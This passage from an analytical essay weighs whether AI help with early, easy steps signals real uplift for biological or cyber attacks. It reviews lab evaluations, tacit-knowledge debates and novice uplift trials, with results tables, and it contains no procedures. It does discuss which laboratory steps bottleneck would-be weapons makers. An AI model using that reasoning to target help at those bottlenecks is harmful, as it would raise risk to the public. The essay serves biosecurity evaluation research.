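The skills may also have become easier to pass on. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, found that changes in science and communications technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but still concluded that ignoring it gives a distorted picture of the threat. Supporters of synthetic biology, which aims to make organisms easier to engineer, expect their field to remove much of the need for craft skill. Marris and colleagues reply that kits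 and online communities can pass on the weaker forms of tacit knowledge but not the stronger ones, which people acquire through practice or from a teacher. An AI model that answers questions about a failing experiment falls somewhere between a manual and a teacher, so studies of earlier technology can't settle how much of the skill it can pass on.

### The argument applied to AI tests

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the biological tests of eight developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or passed expert scores on most of the public question sets. Ho and Berg found that the tests largely missed the two obstacles that sceptics stress, physical skill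 learned by doing and access to a well-equipped laboratory.

They conclude that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. Likewise, failing the easy step in the earlier example was more informative than passing it. But a low score is reassuring only if the people who might misuse the model need its help with that step.

Ho and Berg accept only part of the sceptical argument. They note that expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge is not manual. The Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure this non-manual knowledge through questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, and models had already scored higher. Ho and Berg consider this more informative than a high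 score on textbook questions, but not proof of uplift. Overall, they judge that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make such weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because nobody could rule out the risk.

Another reason to distrust results for separate steps, according to Olvera, is that errors at one step affect the others. Something left over from one procedure can distort a measurement in the next, and a novice may not understand for weeks why the work keeps failing. A team can therefore appear to complete several steps while carrying an undetected error into later ones.

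Suppose a team appears to complete each of six steps 90 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of these apparent successes are sound. If the team can't tell which ones are faulty, and the faults occur independently, 53 percent of its attempts will seem to reach the end, but only 2.5 percent will succeed. A checklist that counts apparent successes would overstate the team's success rate by a factor of about 20.

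One reader of the essay, who reported having worked with DNA, thought it slightly exaggerated the difficulty. In this reader's experience, basic technique and first-year university knowledge are enough for most of the procedures it describes. The reader also thought Aum was a case of "freakish incompetence" that might not be repeated. The disagreement is about how often ordinary competence is enough, which laboratory trials with novices can measure directly.

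Olvera does not expect the barrier to last forever. Some well-funded laboratories already run automated systems that experts have calibrated for particular tasks. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed thought that general-purpose robots guided by AI could eventually make this expertise transferable. Tests of written knowledge would give no warning of that change. A modest improvement in physical work, from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, would therefore matter more than another rise in a test score already near its maximum.

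Governments have long judged the risk from human experts by their experience at the hard steps. After the Soviet collapse, the United States supported programmes to keep former weapons scientists in civilian work because of this experience, even though a single scientist supplies only part of what a weapons programme needs.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it reliably

For cyberattacks, the parallel claim is that finding a flaw is different from exploiting it reliably. Finding a flaw shows that a program can misbehave, but an attacker has to make it misbehave in a useful way, despite the target machine's defences and perhaps without fully knowing its set-up. A method that works once in a test may fail against the next target, and a failed attempt can alert the defender.

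On this view, a model that lists many flaws has completed only an early step. It could find twice as many without giving an attacker another way in. But if it began turning even a few of them into reliable attacks, the risk could rise sharply while the total number of completed steps barely changed.

The comparison with biology fails in two ways. First, an AI agent can often test a program on a private copy within seconds, so it can learn from many failures in an afternoon, whereas a biologist may wait weeks for a result. Second, a finished exploit is software, so others can use it without the skill needed to write it, while a success in the laboratory leaves the next novice with almost as much to learn. A single success at the hard step can therefore remove that step for many attackers, so it is especially important to detect early progress on it.

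### What would count against the view

The most direct evidence against this view would be a trial in which novices with AI help completed the hands-on steps much more often than novices without it. That would mean people could learn from written help the skills that the sociologists thought they could learn only from practice or a teacher. A trial with no such effect would support the view, provided it ran long enough for participants to learn from their failures.

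If models that scored higher on the easy early steps were regularly the first to complete whole attacks on a cyber range, those scores would be a useful warning even if the easy steps had never stopped a human attacker. The view would also lose support if archives or court records showed that many would-be attackers had the laboratory skill but gave up because they couldn't work out a plan.

The claim about hard steps can be wrong on its own. If a model gets good at a supposed bottleneck but complete attempts still fail as often as before, either the evaluators chose the wrong step or another step is just as hard.

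## The case that partial progress is an early warning

Researchers who take partial progress seriously can accept the arithmetic of the six-step example and agree that help with easy steps may add little to an attacker's chance of success today. They still think a rising score is a reason to act, and they have four main, independent arguments for this view.

### A common ability behind different steps

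The same AI model does all the written and computer work along a pathway, and training that improves it at one task usually improves it at others. A model that has become better at planning has probably also become better at troubleshooting, even if nobody has tested that yet.

General tests of language models support this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, with models that did well on one test usually doing well on the rest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73, meaning that scores on one test account for about 31 and 53 percent, respectively, of the variation in scores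 on another. Biology seems to follow the general trend. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's biology tests, Cai (2025) reports that progress on them lines up with progress in other fields.

If performance on the easy and hard steps rose together, that would be enough for a warning, even if doing the easy step didn't help with the hard one. Evaluators could often test the easy step, which takes fewer resources, and treat a rise in performance as a sign that performance on the hard step had probably risen too.

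The best objection is that these correlations come from similar tests. None of the ten tests required anyone to handle living cells, and the study of 156 models lists the close agreement as a limitation because many of the tests measure the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all six of its main tests, but the one between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions was only 0.04. That study required only five models per comparison, so the figure is uncertain.

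Performance can also differ widely between two steps that look closely related. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested five leading AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent had to commit to a next step, which graders compared with the laboratory's decision. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. This was a small test by a company, with one run per task, and it doesn't refute a common ability, since both skills may be improving together. But it shows that a wide gap can remain between two steps that follow a common trend, and the correlations don't indicate when such a gap will close.

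The argument is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, where an agent can attempt every step itself. In a laboratory, the hard step also depends on a person. As the two-group calculation showed, a model that gets everyone through an early step doesn't make them better at the next one.

### More chances to learn and finish

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a laboratory trial in which novices with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of 22 recorded steps but did not complete the core tasks more often. They argue that this progress could still matter because people who reach later steps "may be more likely to eventually achieve completion" than people who fail early.

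Someone who reaches the hard step in the second week can try it, learn from what went wrong and try again, while someone who never gets past planning learns nothing about that step. As in the earlier example with nine weeks of preparatory work, time saved on the easy steps can be used for more attempts at the hard one. The trial lasted eight weeks, but a determined group could keep going for years.

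Intermediate steps also make a real improvement easier to detect, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial with about 76 people in each group. If AI doubled the odds of success on every outcome, successes on a step that half the people pass without AI would rise from 38 to about 51. Successes on a final outcome that 6 percent reach without AI would rise from about five to about nine, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. So an effect can appear in the step counts well before a trial of this size could detect it in completions. Active Site acknowledges that the separate tasks are less direct proxies for completing the whole sequence.

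The weakness of this argument is that it only establishes a possibility. Nobody followed the participants after the trial to see who would have finished with more time. Comparing those who got far with those who failed early wouldn't settle the question either, because the first group was probably more able to begin with.

Extra tries also help only if people can learn from their failures, and Olvera doubts that novices working alone can. The trial already allowed unlimited attempts within its eight weeks, so participants had some chance to learn by repetition. A longer trial could show whether those with AI eventually do better than those without it. Without such a trial, this argument is a good reason to distrust a short trial that finds no effect, but we can't estimate from it how large the delayed effect might be.

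### Acting before proof arrives

Only an illegal experiment or an attack could prove end-to-end success with a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that prohibitions often prevent testing and that much of the evidence about malicious actors and their bottlenecks is confidential. On this view, nobody can safely produce the strongest evidence, so decisions have to rest on weaker kinds.

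SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest:

| Rank | Kind of evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | Theoretical arguments | Quick and cheap, and enough to start the field | Unlikely to persuade sceptics or justify a costly decision |
| 2 | Evaluations, including benchmarks | Repeatable and comparable across models | Poorly understood link to real harm |
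| 3 | Laboratory uplift studies | Measure what people achieve with AI | Slow and expensive, and a poor design can hide a real effect |
| 4 (strongest) | Incidents and near misses | Closest to conclusive | Come too late, and AI's contribution may be hard to establish |

Benchmarks, which are sets of automatically run test tasks, rank above theory because they measure an actual model, but below uplift studies because they don't show what a person can do with the model in a laboratory. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development, which fall between reasoning about how a drug should work and trying it on patients. Like Ho and Berg, SecureBio thinks a low score can help rule out a danger if testers have tried hard to draw out what the model knows. But it warns that wrongly ruling out a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm.

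Another reason to act early is that trials are slow. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors writes that the trial took a team of four more than a year, and that developers released four new leading models in that time. Safeguards also take months to build, so the co-author urges companies to develop them before a trial shows an urgent need. Waiting a few months for a trial may be tolerable if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, but that isn't possible if the release can't be undone.

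*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of questions that test hazardous knowledge, and it defends such testing even if the "true" bottleneck is equipment or materials. Automation and outsourcing may weaken those bottlenecks, and some knowledge helps people get around them. Knowledge of more dangerous threats also increases expected harm even if attempts are as likely to fail as before, because a success would do more damage.

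One objection is that weak evidence doesn't become stronger because better evidence is hard to get. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed theoretical model or empirical analysis of how access to information raises risk across the whole chain from planning to harm. If nobody knows how a test score relates to harm, pointing out how bad it would be to miss a danger doesn't establish the relationship. The same reasoning could justify acting on almost any alarming result, and precautions have drawbacks, such as models refusing legitimate scientific questions.

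According to the post for METR, models now also outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so those tests can no longer clearly rule out risk. Their cost advantage over the trial is also smaller than it looks. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another, though benchmarks are still much cheaper to run again on a new model.

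Some hard steps can also be tested despite the ban on weapons experiments. The trial used a harmless virus, so Hong and colleagues could observe people doing hands-on work without anyone making something dangerous. Ho and Berg note that such trials can overstate uplift by providing a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or understate it by ending too soon. Still, better evidence is out of reach mainly for the late stages and the complete pathway.

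SecureBio proposes answering this objection by using a few good trials to calibrate many cheap tests. Researchers would record where AI advice failed the participants and check whether a benchmark detects the same failures. If the difference in uplift between two models matched the difference in their benchmark scores, later models might need only the benchmark. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune markers that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects. This would answer much of the objection, but SecureBio considers only one trial so far large enough, and that trial found no clear effect on completion that could be used to calibrate a benchmark.

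### Whether laboratory skill can be put into words

Brent and McKelvey dispute the sceptics' central premise in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that developers are wrong to take reassurance from tacit knowledge in their safety assessments. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, they define knowledge as tacit only until someone can express it. They then break laboratory skill into separate capabilities and argue that a model could give guidance on each.

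Brent and McKelvey first studied a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who built a bomb in 2011, relying mostly on online sources. His notes describe practical choices and repeated troubleshooting, and the researchers claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory procedures used with animal viruses. They then drew on this case and past efforts to document virology procedures to list "elements of success" that language can convey.

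Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024 about a virology test case and compared the answers with the list. They found the answers accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users, including people without formal expertise.

Other work supports the idea that models can express practical knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on unpublished questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, some of which were meant to be answerable only by people who had tried the procedure. Every model tested scored above 63 percent, the score of a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. Outside biology, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that models can learn from experts' decisions and describe knowledge that the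 experts struggle to state.

The main reply is that a novice may be unable to perform a task even when a model describes it well. Brent and McKelvey assessed the guidance that models wrote, but did not test whether novices could follow it. The same objection applies to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), although it did test people. Novices with AI often reached expert level, and the study infers that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. But its participants worked on computers, so it couldn't observe whether they had gained any manual skill.

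In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects the definition itself. She does not name Brent and McKelvey, but she criticises analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to tips that better tools can put into words. She argues that some tacit knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when the team separates, and that individuals may have skills they don't know they have. Even with error-free instructions, a novice would lack the skill to carry them out or adapt them to a different laboratory. One Soviet factory received extensive written procedures and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but still needed five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them.

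That case supports her view of large-scale production, but it doesn't show how much skill a smaller task needs. The Norwegian case is also limited, because the man made a chemical explosive, and many sceptics already accept that chemical weapons depend less on hands-on skill than biological ones do. His success shows only that such work is possible, and the number of people who tried something similar and gave up is unknown.

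Both sides can find support in the trial. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at growing cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor, so the barrier had been overstated for that task. But those novices had only the internet, as the Norwegian did, so their success also suggests that people can sometimes overcome the barrier without AI, which leaves less room for uplift.

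Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation for the trial's result in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. This weakens both the claim that models of that period could reliably guide a novice and the claim that the novices failed because they lacked hand skills. Newer models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, improvement on written tests could soon matter a great deal in the laboratory. It would matter much less if the main obstacle was hand skill.

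Brent and McKelvey show that nobody should assume a step is safe just because people call it tacit, but their evidence does not establish that the models they questioned could guide a novice through the work.

### Later capability and present risk

Partial progress might be evidence that a later model will pass the hard step, or that the current model already makes harm more likely. Writers often move from one claim to the other without new evidence. The common-ability argument supports only the claim about later models. If a model completes half of a cyberattack, that may be a good sign that its successor will complete the rest, even if the current model is no use to an attacker who needs the whole attack.

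Brent and McKelvey make a claim about present risk. Supporting it requires knowing what a particular kind of actor can do with today's model at the step where that actor would otherwise fail, which may not be the step that stops most people. SecureBio's author guesses that the first offenders will be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help. A model that does one supposedly easy step could let such a person complete the pathway, whatever its success implies about future models.

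The two claims also support different decisions. The post for METR separates the question of when a company should start developing safeguards from the question of when it must have them working reliably. Evidence that the next model may pass the hard step can justify starting, while evidence of present risk is a reason to have safeguards working now. The co-author could therefore consistently report that the trial had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat and still urge companies to prepare.

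Even a clear gain in laboratory skill wouldn't raise risk by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a future repeat of the trial. They associated a fivefold uplift with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests they expected other obstacles to remain.

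### Findings that would weaken the case

The common-ability argument would be hard to defend if several generations of models got better at the early steps but not at the hard step. Its supporters would need to say beforehand how long a delay they expect, because otherwise they could answer any failure at the hard step by saying that the warning hasn't come true yet.

A longer laboratory trial could test the claim about learning. If participants with AI still reached later steps sooner but, after many more months, finished no more often than those without it, the extra chances to learn would have helped them little. Repeated trials could also weaken the case for using benchmarks as substitutes for trials, if models with higher scores helped people in the laboratory no more than models with lower scores.

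Researchers could test Brent and McKelvey's argument by having novices attempt a harmless task using written guidance that experts had checked and corrected. If most of the novices still failed at the hands-on steps, bad advice could not be the reason, and more accurate models would not be enough to get them through.

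## Whether AI advice helps novices past the hard steps of laboratory work

The best evidence on this question comes from a trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, because participants had to do laboratory work as well as read about it. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so most knew some science. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

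Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone, including the internet group, first took a four-hour course on using these models.

Each person worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Staff stated each goal but gave no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

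The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus, which together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. They also supplied finished DNA for virus production, so a mistake in DNA assembly couldn't spoil the later task. A real attempt would be easier in other ways, because the participants couldn't ask anyone for advice or study outside their sessions.

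### How many people succeeded

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

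Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded at all three core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the result isn't evidence that AI made people perform worse. It also doesn't rule out a large benefit, because the uncertainty interval extends to 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

The trial had been designed for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates that occurred, it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial could therefore easily have missed a useful effect.

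The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 53 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with 42 in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in its favour about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant gap. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, and half of the internet group by about day 45. Those who succeeded typically needed three attempts with AI and four without.

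Those tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only a benefit, and two-sided tests would have given weaker results. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result near the significance threshold isn't very surprising. Still, the faster times and smaller number of attempts also suggest a benefit.

To get more from the sparse data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86 percent probability of any benefit. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a fivefold benefit looks very unlikely for novices using AI models of that period. The estimate is for a single task and can't simply be multiplied across three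 tasks. That would give a factor of 2.9, but the same statistical model gives an estimate of 1.3 for completing all three core tasks.

### Where each group dropped out

The AI group led at 21 of 22 steps when the last four tasks are divided more finely. Active Site's shorter summary of the trial gives the count as 16 of 17 and doesn't explain the difference. In both counts, the only exception is the final step of DNA assembly.

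The 22 steps overlap, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches a late step also counts at all the earlier ones in that task. A lead in starting a task can therefore persist through several later counts. This makes the AI group's lead at 21 of the 22 steps weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. In that case, if both groups were equally likely to lead at each step, a result this lopsided in the AI group's favour would happen less than once in 100,000 tries. Ten of the 22 steps record only that someone started a task or requested materials, before producing any result at the bench.

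A better measure is how far each person got. When Hong and colleagues modelled this for each task, the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81 to 96 percent. That is fairly good evidence that AI helped people progress, but it is much weaker than the score of 21 to 1 suggests.

The researchers also chose a checkpoint for each task before the trial, usually fairly late in the work. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

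| Task | Reached the checkpoint, AI | Reached the checkpoint, internet | Finished, AI | Finished, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 58 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA | 22 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Producing virus | 10 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 14 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Most people who failed a task did so before its checkpoint. In DNA assembly, for example, 55 AI users and 58 internet users did not reach it. In the cell-growing task, the AI group kept its lead to the end, with nine more people than the internet group reaching the checkpoint and eleven more finishing. In DNA assembly and RNA measurement, the AI group lost most of its lead after the checkpoint. Across those two tasks, the AI group reached the checkpoint 36 times and finished 20 times, while the internet group reached it 25 times and finished 19 times.

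The largest drop was in DNA assembly, where 12 of the 22 AI users who reached the checkpoint finished, compared with 14 of the 18 internet users. With so few people, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The comparison may also be unfair, because AI could have helped less able people reach the checkpoint, as in the two-group example, where the model got everyone through the first step.

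DNA assembly also accounts for the low number of AI users who completed the core tasks. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce virus. In the AI group, 53 of 77 grew cells, 14 of those 53 produced virus, and 4 of those 14 had also assembled the DNA. In the internet group, 42 of 76 grew cells, 9 of those 42 produced virus, and 5 of those 9 had also assembled the DNA. AI users did better at the first two tasks, but ten of them failed to complete the core tasks only because of DNA assembly, compared with four internet users. The difference in DNA assembly could easily be due to chance, but without it more AI users than internet users would have completed the core tasks.

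The participants' conversations with the models suggest why this task was different. To assemble the DNA, people had to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments and materials, and the models often gave them the wrong ones. AI users first requested materials sooner than the others but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. A checkpoint that counted any request would therefore have shown more progress from AI use than one that counted only correct requests.

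Some people were also better at the work than others. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing virus, about two people in each group would have done both, but four did in one group and five in the other. Multiplying the separate success rates would also have wrongly put the AI group slightly ahead. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells, while prior biology experience made no clear difference.

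### The checkpoint for virus production

For virus production, the checkpoint count seems to contradict the other results. Ten people in each group reached the checkpoint, but Hong and colleagues report that the AI group led at every step of the task. Also, 14 AI users finished, although only ten had reached the checkpoint that was supposed to come first.

The definitions explain most of this. The checkpoint required more than 25 percent of a participant's cells to show uptake of the supplied DNA, while the corresponding step required only 5 percent. The final result depended on the amount of virus produced. A participant with uptake between the two thresholds could therefore fail the checkpoint, pass the step and still produce enough virus.

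Hong and colleagues also lowered the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little DNA to produce the original amount. They made the change after the trial but before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour one group. They don't describe a matching change to the checkpoint, which may therefore have been too strict.

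At least four AI users therefore succeeded without passing the checkpoint. The agents in Højmark and colleagues' tests similarly reached right answers by routes that the milestones did not describe. An evaluator who looked only at the checkpoint would conclude that AI made no difference to virus production. In the final results, participants with AI succeeded about 1.5 times as often as those without it, but that difference is also too uncertain to establish a benefit.

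### Easy steps, small numbers or too little time

If AI had helped only with the easy steps, AI users would have led early and lost their lead at the harder work. That is roughly what happened in DNA assembly and RNA measurement, and the models' poor advice about materials is a plausible cause in DNA assembly. In growing cells, however, AI users finished more often, sooner and in fewer attempts. But this turned out to be the easiest of the core tasks, and even if everyone in the internet group had succeeded at it, the group's overall success rate would have been only about 1.8 times as high.

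AI may instead have helped throughout, with too few people finishing to show it. The low statistical power and the pooled estimate of 1.4 support this, as do the results for virus production and RNA measurement, since both favoured AI and neither interval rules out a tripling of success. The DNA assembly result fits less well because its interval ends at 1.69, which makes a doubling of success on that task unlikely, at least for these models and participants.

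The third possibility is that the trial ended too early. By the end, AI users had passed the checkpoint for DNA assembly or RNA measurement but not completed the task in 16 cases, compared with 6 for the internet group. If half of these had eventually succeeded, AI users would have completed those tasks 28 times and the internet group 22 times, instead of 20 and 19. The RNA task also opened only at the 23rd of 39 sessions, so participants had less than half the trial to complete it.

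Other timing data support that explanation less. The researchers let participants start DNA assembly early because they expected it to take longer, but AI users finished it no sooner than the other group. In both groups, people who succeeded at assembling DNA, producing virus or measuring RNA typically needed only two attempts. But that figure excludes people who were still trying when the trial ended, some of whom might have needed only another week.

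No single explanation fits all the tasks. The claim that AI helped only with easy steps is too strong for growing cells but may be right for DNA assembly. The numbers for virus production and RNA measurement are too small to tell whether it holds there. The timing data don't show whether more time would have widened the AI group's lead.

None of the three explanations accounts for how participants divided their time. They chose which tasks to work on, and AI users finished growing cells earlier, so some may then have spent more time on virus production and less on DNA assembly. In that case, AI's help with growing cells would have reduced success at DNA assembly, and the DNA assembly results would understate how useful the models were.

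### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier, much smaller study found a larger gap in completions. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an older OpenAI model, and the other five could use only the internet. Their task, which would take about three days, was to introduce a gene into laboratory bacteria and get them to make a harmless protein.

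On the first attempt, three of the five AI users completed the task, compared with one of the five people who didn't use AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI users would still occur by chance about one time in four.

The second day was the bottleneck. On the first day, all five AI users and four of the five people in the internet group succeeded. On the second, three of the five AI users succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining in the internet group. Everyone who passed the second day also passed the third. So in this pilot, unlike in DNA assembly, AI users did better at the step where most people failed, and more of them finished as a result. But two more successes in the internet group on the second day would have removed that lead.

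Results after a second attempt are harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four of five AI users and three of five internet users succeeded, but they describe only two successes in the internet group. Experts had also offered help to people who got stuck, so the later results don't show what AI or the internet could do alone. The researchers call the study a pilot and say its results are consistent with uplift, and a study of ten people can't show much more than that.

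The pilot also shows how a model can fail in the laboratory without lacking biological knowledge. An early version of the study used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak. The model often told participants to press a red button on equipment that had none, and they also found it distracting. They had fewer such problems with o1, but some said that reading its long answers slowed them down.

### Large gains on screen

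AI helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 6.9. They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had expert results for comparison.

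| Study | Participants | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-week laboratory trial | 153 novices | Random groups, five tasks at the bench | Completed the core tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | Random groups, one three-day task at the bench | Completed the task on the first attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Computer-based study | 57 novices | 10 people alternating between conditions, 47 in separate groups | About 4.2 times as accurate with AI |

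The computer-based study was also small in some respects. Ten people from non-scientific fields such as English or philosophy answered the shorter questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each. A few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, and everyone knew when they were using AI. These problems make the exact size of the gain uncertain, but they seem unlikely to explain a difference this large.

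Differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation for the contrast with the laboratory trial than differences between the models. Both studies included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although few people in the computer-based study used Claude Opus 4.

A novice can answer a written problem by submitting a model's answer unchanged, and the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice what is happening, describe it to the model, judge the reply and follow the advice by hand.

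A large ratio can also mean a small absolute change when people start from a low level. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the computer-based study, gives average accuracy as 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. On those figures, novices with AI still got about five in six answers wrong. By contrast, 55 percent succeeded at growing cells without AI, so help could not have doubled the rate.

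The internet was also more useful for laboratory work than for answering hard written questions. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like, and the internet group could watch as many as they liked over eight weeks. They could also learn from failed attempts, so AI had less to add to the demonstrations and feedback they already had.

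Many things also have to go right in a laboratory task. Suppose a task depends on four decisions and one hands-on step, and AI raises the chance of getting each decision right from 0.6 to 0.8. In a test that allowed one answer to each, the chance of getting all four right would rise from 13 to 41 percent. But people in a laboratory can notice a failure, look for the mistake and try again. If most of the internet group can get through the decisions by searching repeatedly, and only one person in five can do the hands-on step, the two groups might finish at similar rates. A large gain on written problems would then be consistent with a small gain at the bench.

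In both kinds of study, novices got less from the models than they could have. Four in ten AI users in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. The trial's co-author, writing for METR, argues that such trials measure a model's ability together with people's skill in using it, and so may underestimate what more practised users could achieve.

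Using the models better might not have changed the result. People who used them more, or uploaded more images, did not clearly do better at growing cells. This is weak evidence because the heaviest users may have been those having the most trouble. During the trial, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

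### Evidence on newer models

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. The newest models in the eight-week trial were GPT-5, which arrived with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived in the final week. These models are now more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to the most that current systems could help novices.

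AISI has made stronger claims than the trial supports. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure, and that novices with AI access can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But success alone doesn't show that AI helped, since many novices in the eight-week trial grew cells without it.

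The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year to keep up with new models. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model costs relatively little. The first trial also provides a baseline for novices without AI, so a later gain of, for example, 15 percentage points would be easier to interpret. But repeating the trial with novices wouldn't show how much AI helps trained people, who can recognise bad advice and may be stuck at a different step. According to the post, trials with expert teams would probably be substantially harder to organise.

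DNA assembly is the task most worth watching in a repeat trial, because better advice alone could correct part of what went wrong there. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools already make fewer mistakes in analysing sequences. Ten of the 77 AI users failed only at DNA assembly. If better advice had got all ten through it, 14 of the 77 (18 percent) would have completed the core tasks, instead of four (5.2 percent).

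## Whether completed steps predict completed attacks on computer networks

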